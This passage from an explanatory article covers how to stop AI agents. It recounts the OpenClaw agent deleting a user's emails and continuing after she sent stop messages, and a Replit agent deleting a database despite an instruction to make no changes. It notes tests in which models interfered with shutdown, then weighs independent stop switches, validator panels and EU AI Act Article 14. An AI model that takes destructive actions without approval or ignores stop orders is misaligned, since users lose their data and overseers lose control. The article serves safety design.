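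The other incident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home, to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval before deleting them. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the software had to condense the conversation to fit the model's text limit. Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost at this point. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop. She ran to the computer and ended the program there.

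| | Replit, 2025 | OpenClaw, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Make no changes without permission | Ask before acting, then stop |
| When the user gave it | Before the deletion | Before and during the deletions |
| How it reached the agent | As text in the conversation | As text in the conversation |
| What limited the damage | Restoring the database | Ending the program on the computer |

Only the OpenClaw case involved a stop order during the damaging action. Lemkin gave his instruction earlier, and a single command did the damage, so a stop button would probably not have helped him. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects the live database even if the agent disregards its instructions.

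### Why a stop order needs its own channel

Yue's messages went to the same agent that was deleting her emails. Nobody has established exactly why they failed, but an order sent this way works only if the agent receives it, interprets it correctly and acts on it, so it depends on the component that may have failed. An agent could also pause briefly and then resume its original task, much as MCAS renewed its commands after the pilots' corrections. In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

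An agent that always obeys stop orders can still stop too late if it doesn't check for them often enough. Suppose an agent deletes five emails a second and checks for new messages only after each batch of 500. If a stop order arrives just after a batch begins, the agent won't read it for about 100 seconds and will delete about 500 more emails in that time.

An independent switch acts on the software that carries out the agent's commands. It might end the program, as Yue did, or withdraw the agent's access to the email account. The X-62A pilots have this kind of control because they can disengage the AI without its cooperation. The switch also has to be within reach, unlike Yue's, which she had to run to.

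Stopping the agent is enough only if whatever it controls can safely be left alone. An inbox can be left indefinitely. A half-finished change to a database might leave it unusable, so the software needs a way to undo the change. A working backup matters more the more urgently a process needs control, and an aircraft needs another pilot immediately.

### Fallbacks proposed in 2026

Recent proposals would deny language models the final decision over consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues suggest using the models to interpret scenes and propose plans, but not to control the vehicle directly. The model's component should report "unknown" when it is too uncertain, so that the rest of the system does not treat its guess as fact. Their Simplex layer, still untested, would provide the fallback.

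Grosvenor and colleagues, who develop a commercial system called GURU, divide authority similarly. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physical model or algorithm makes the final decision. A language model only translates people's intentions into the system's internal language and helps them review evidence.

Their strongest results come from engineering simulations. For aircraft shapes the system had not seen before, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 attempts. This shows that the approach can be useful, but it is weak evidence about safety in a crisis because a failed simulation hurts nobody. For nuclear reactors, they have tested detection of unusual readings, but several parts of the proposed control system are still research goals.

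*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) is about agents that manage cloud computing. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent that has to free disk space misunderstands a folder called "active" and deletes the only usable backups. An ordinary access check would not catch this, because the command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

Under the proposal, the agent cannot make the change itself. It submits the change and its evidence to a panel of other language-model agents with roles such as security auditor. A separate gate makes the change only if the panel approves it. An operator could therefore stop all changes at the gate, whether or not the agent read the order to stop.

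He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios. Unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single validator to 0.3% with the panel, but the panel typically caused a delay of about 1.5 to 4 seconds. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, which are probably the hardest for a panel.

The panel is also vulnerable to common-cause failures. Suppose three validators each approve 18.5% of unsafe changes, and a change needs approval from all three. The panel approves about 0.6% of unsafe changes (0.185³) if the validators' mistakes are independent, but 18.5% if they always make the same mistakes. He and Yu require the validators to have different models and roles because models with similar training data may share blind spots.

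| Proposal | Tested | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | – | The whole system |
| Grosvenor and colleagues | Engineering simulations and some space and reactor monitoring tasks | Integrated reactor control |
| He and Yu | Approval of changes in 500 invented scenarios | Protection of a real service in an emergency |

None of these tests involved a verified controller taking over from a language-model agent that had failed while running a critical physical process. The members of He and Yu's panel are themselves language models, so the panel is not a verified fallback. If it rejects a change, the system stays as it was. That is a sensible default for a request to delete backups, but not when the current state is dangerous.

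### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The overseer must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on automation.

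The article does not require the stop control to be independent of the model. But if an agent can keep going after it receives a stop message, it would be hard to argue that the message alone is a procedure that brings the system to a halt. The words "in a safe state" also matter, because cutting power to a controller could count as a stop but leave the process out of control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

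Article 14 would not have covered most of the systems described here even if it had been in force. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, such as the X-62A's agents, and leaves civil aircraft and cars mainly to their own safety laws. A personal email assistant or coding tool would probably not count as high-risk.
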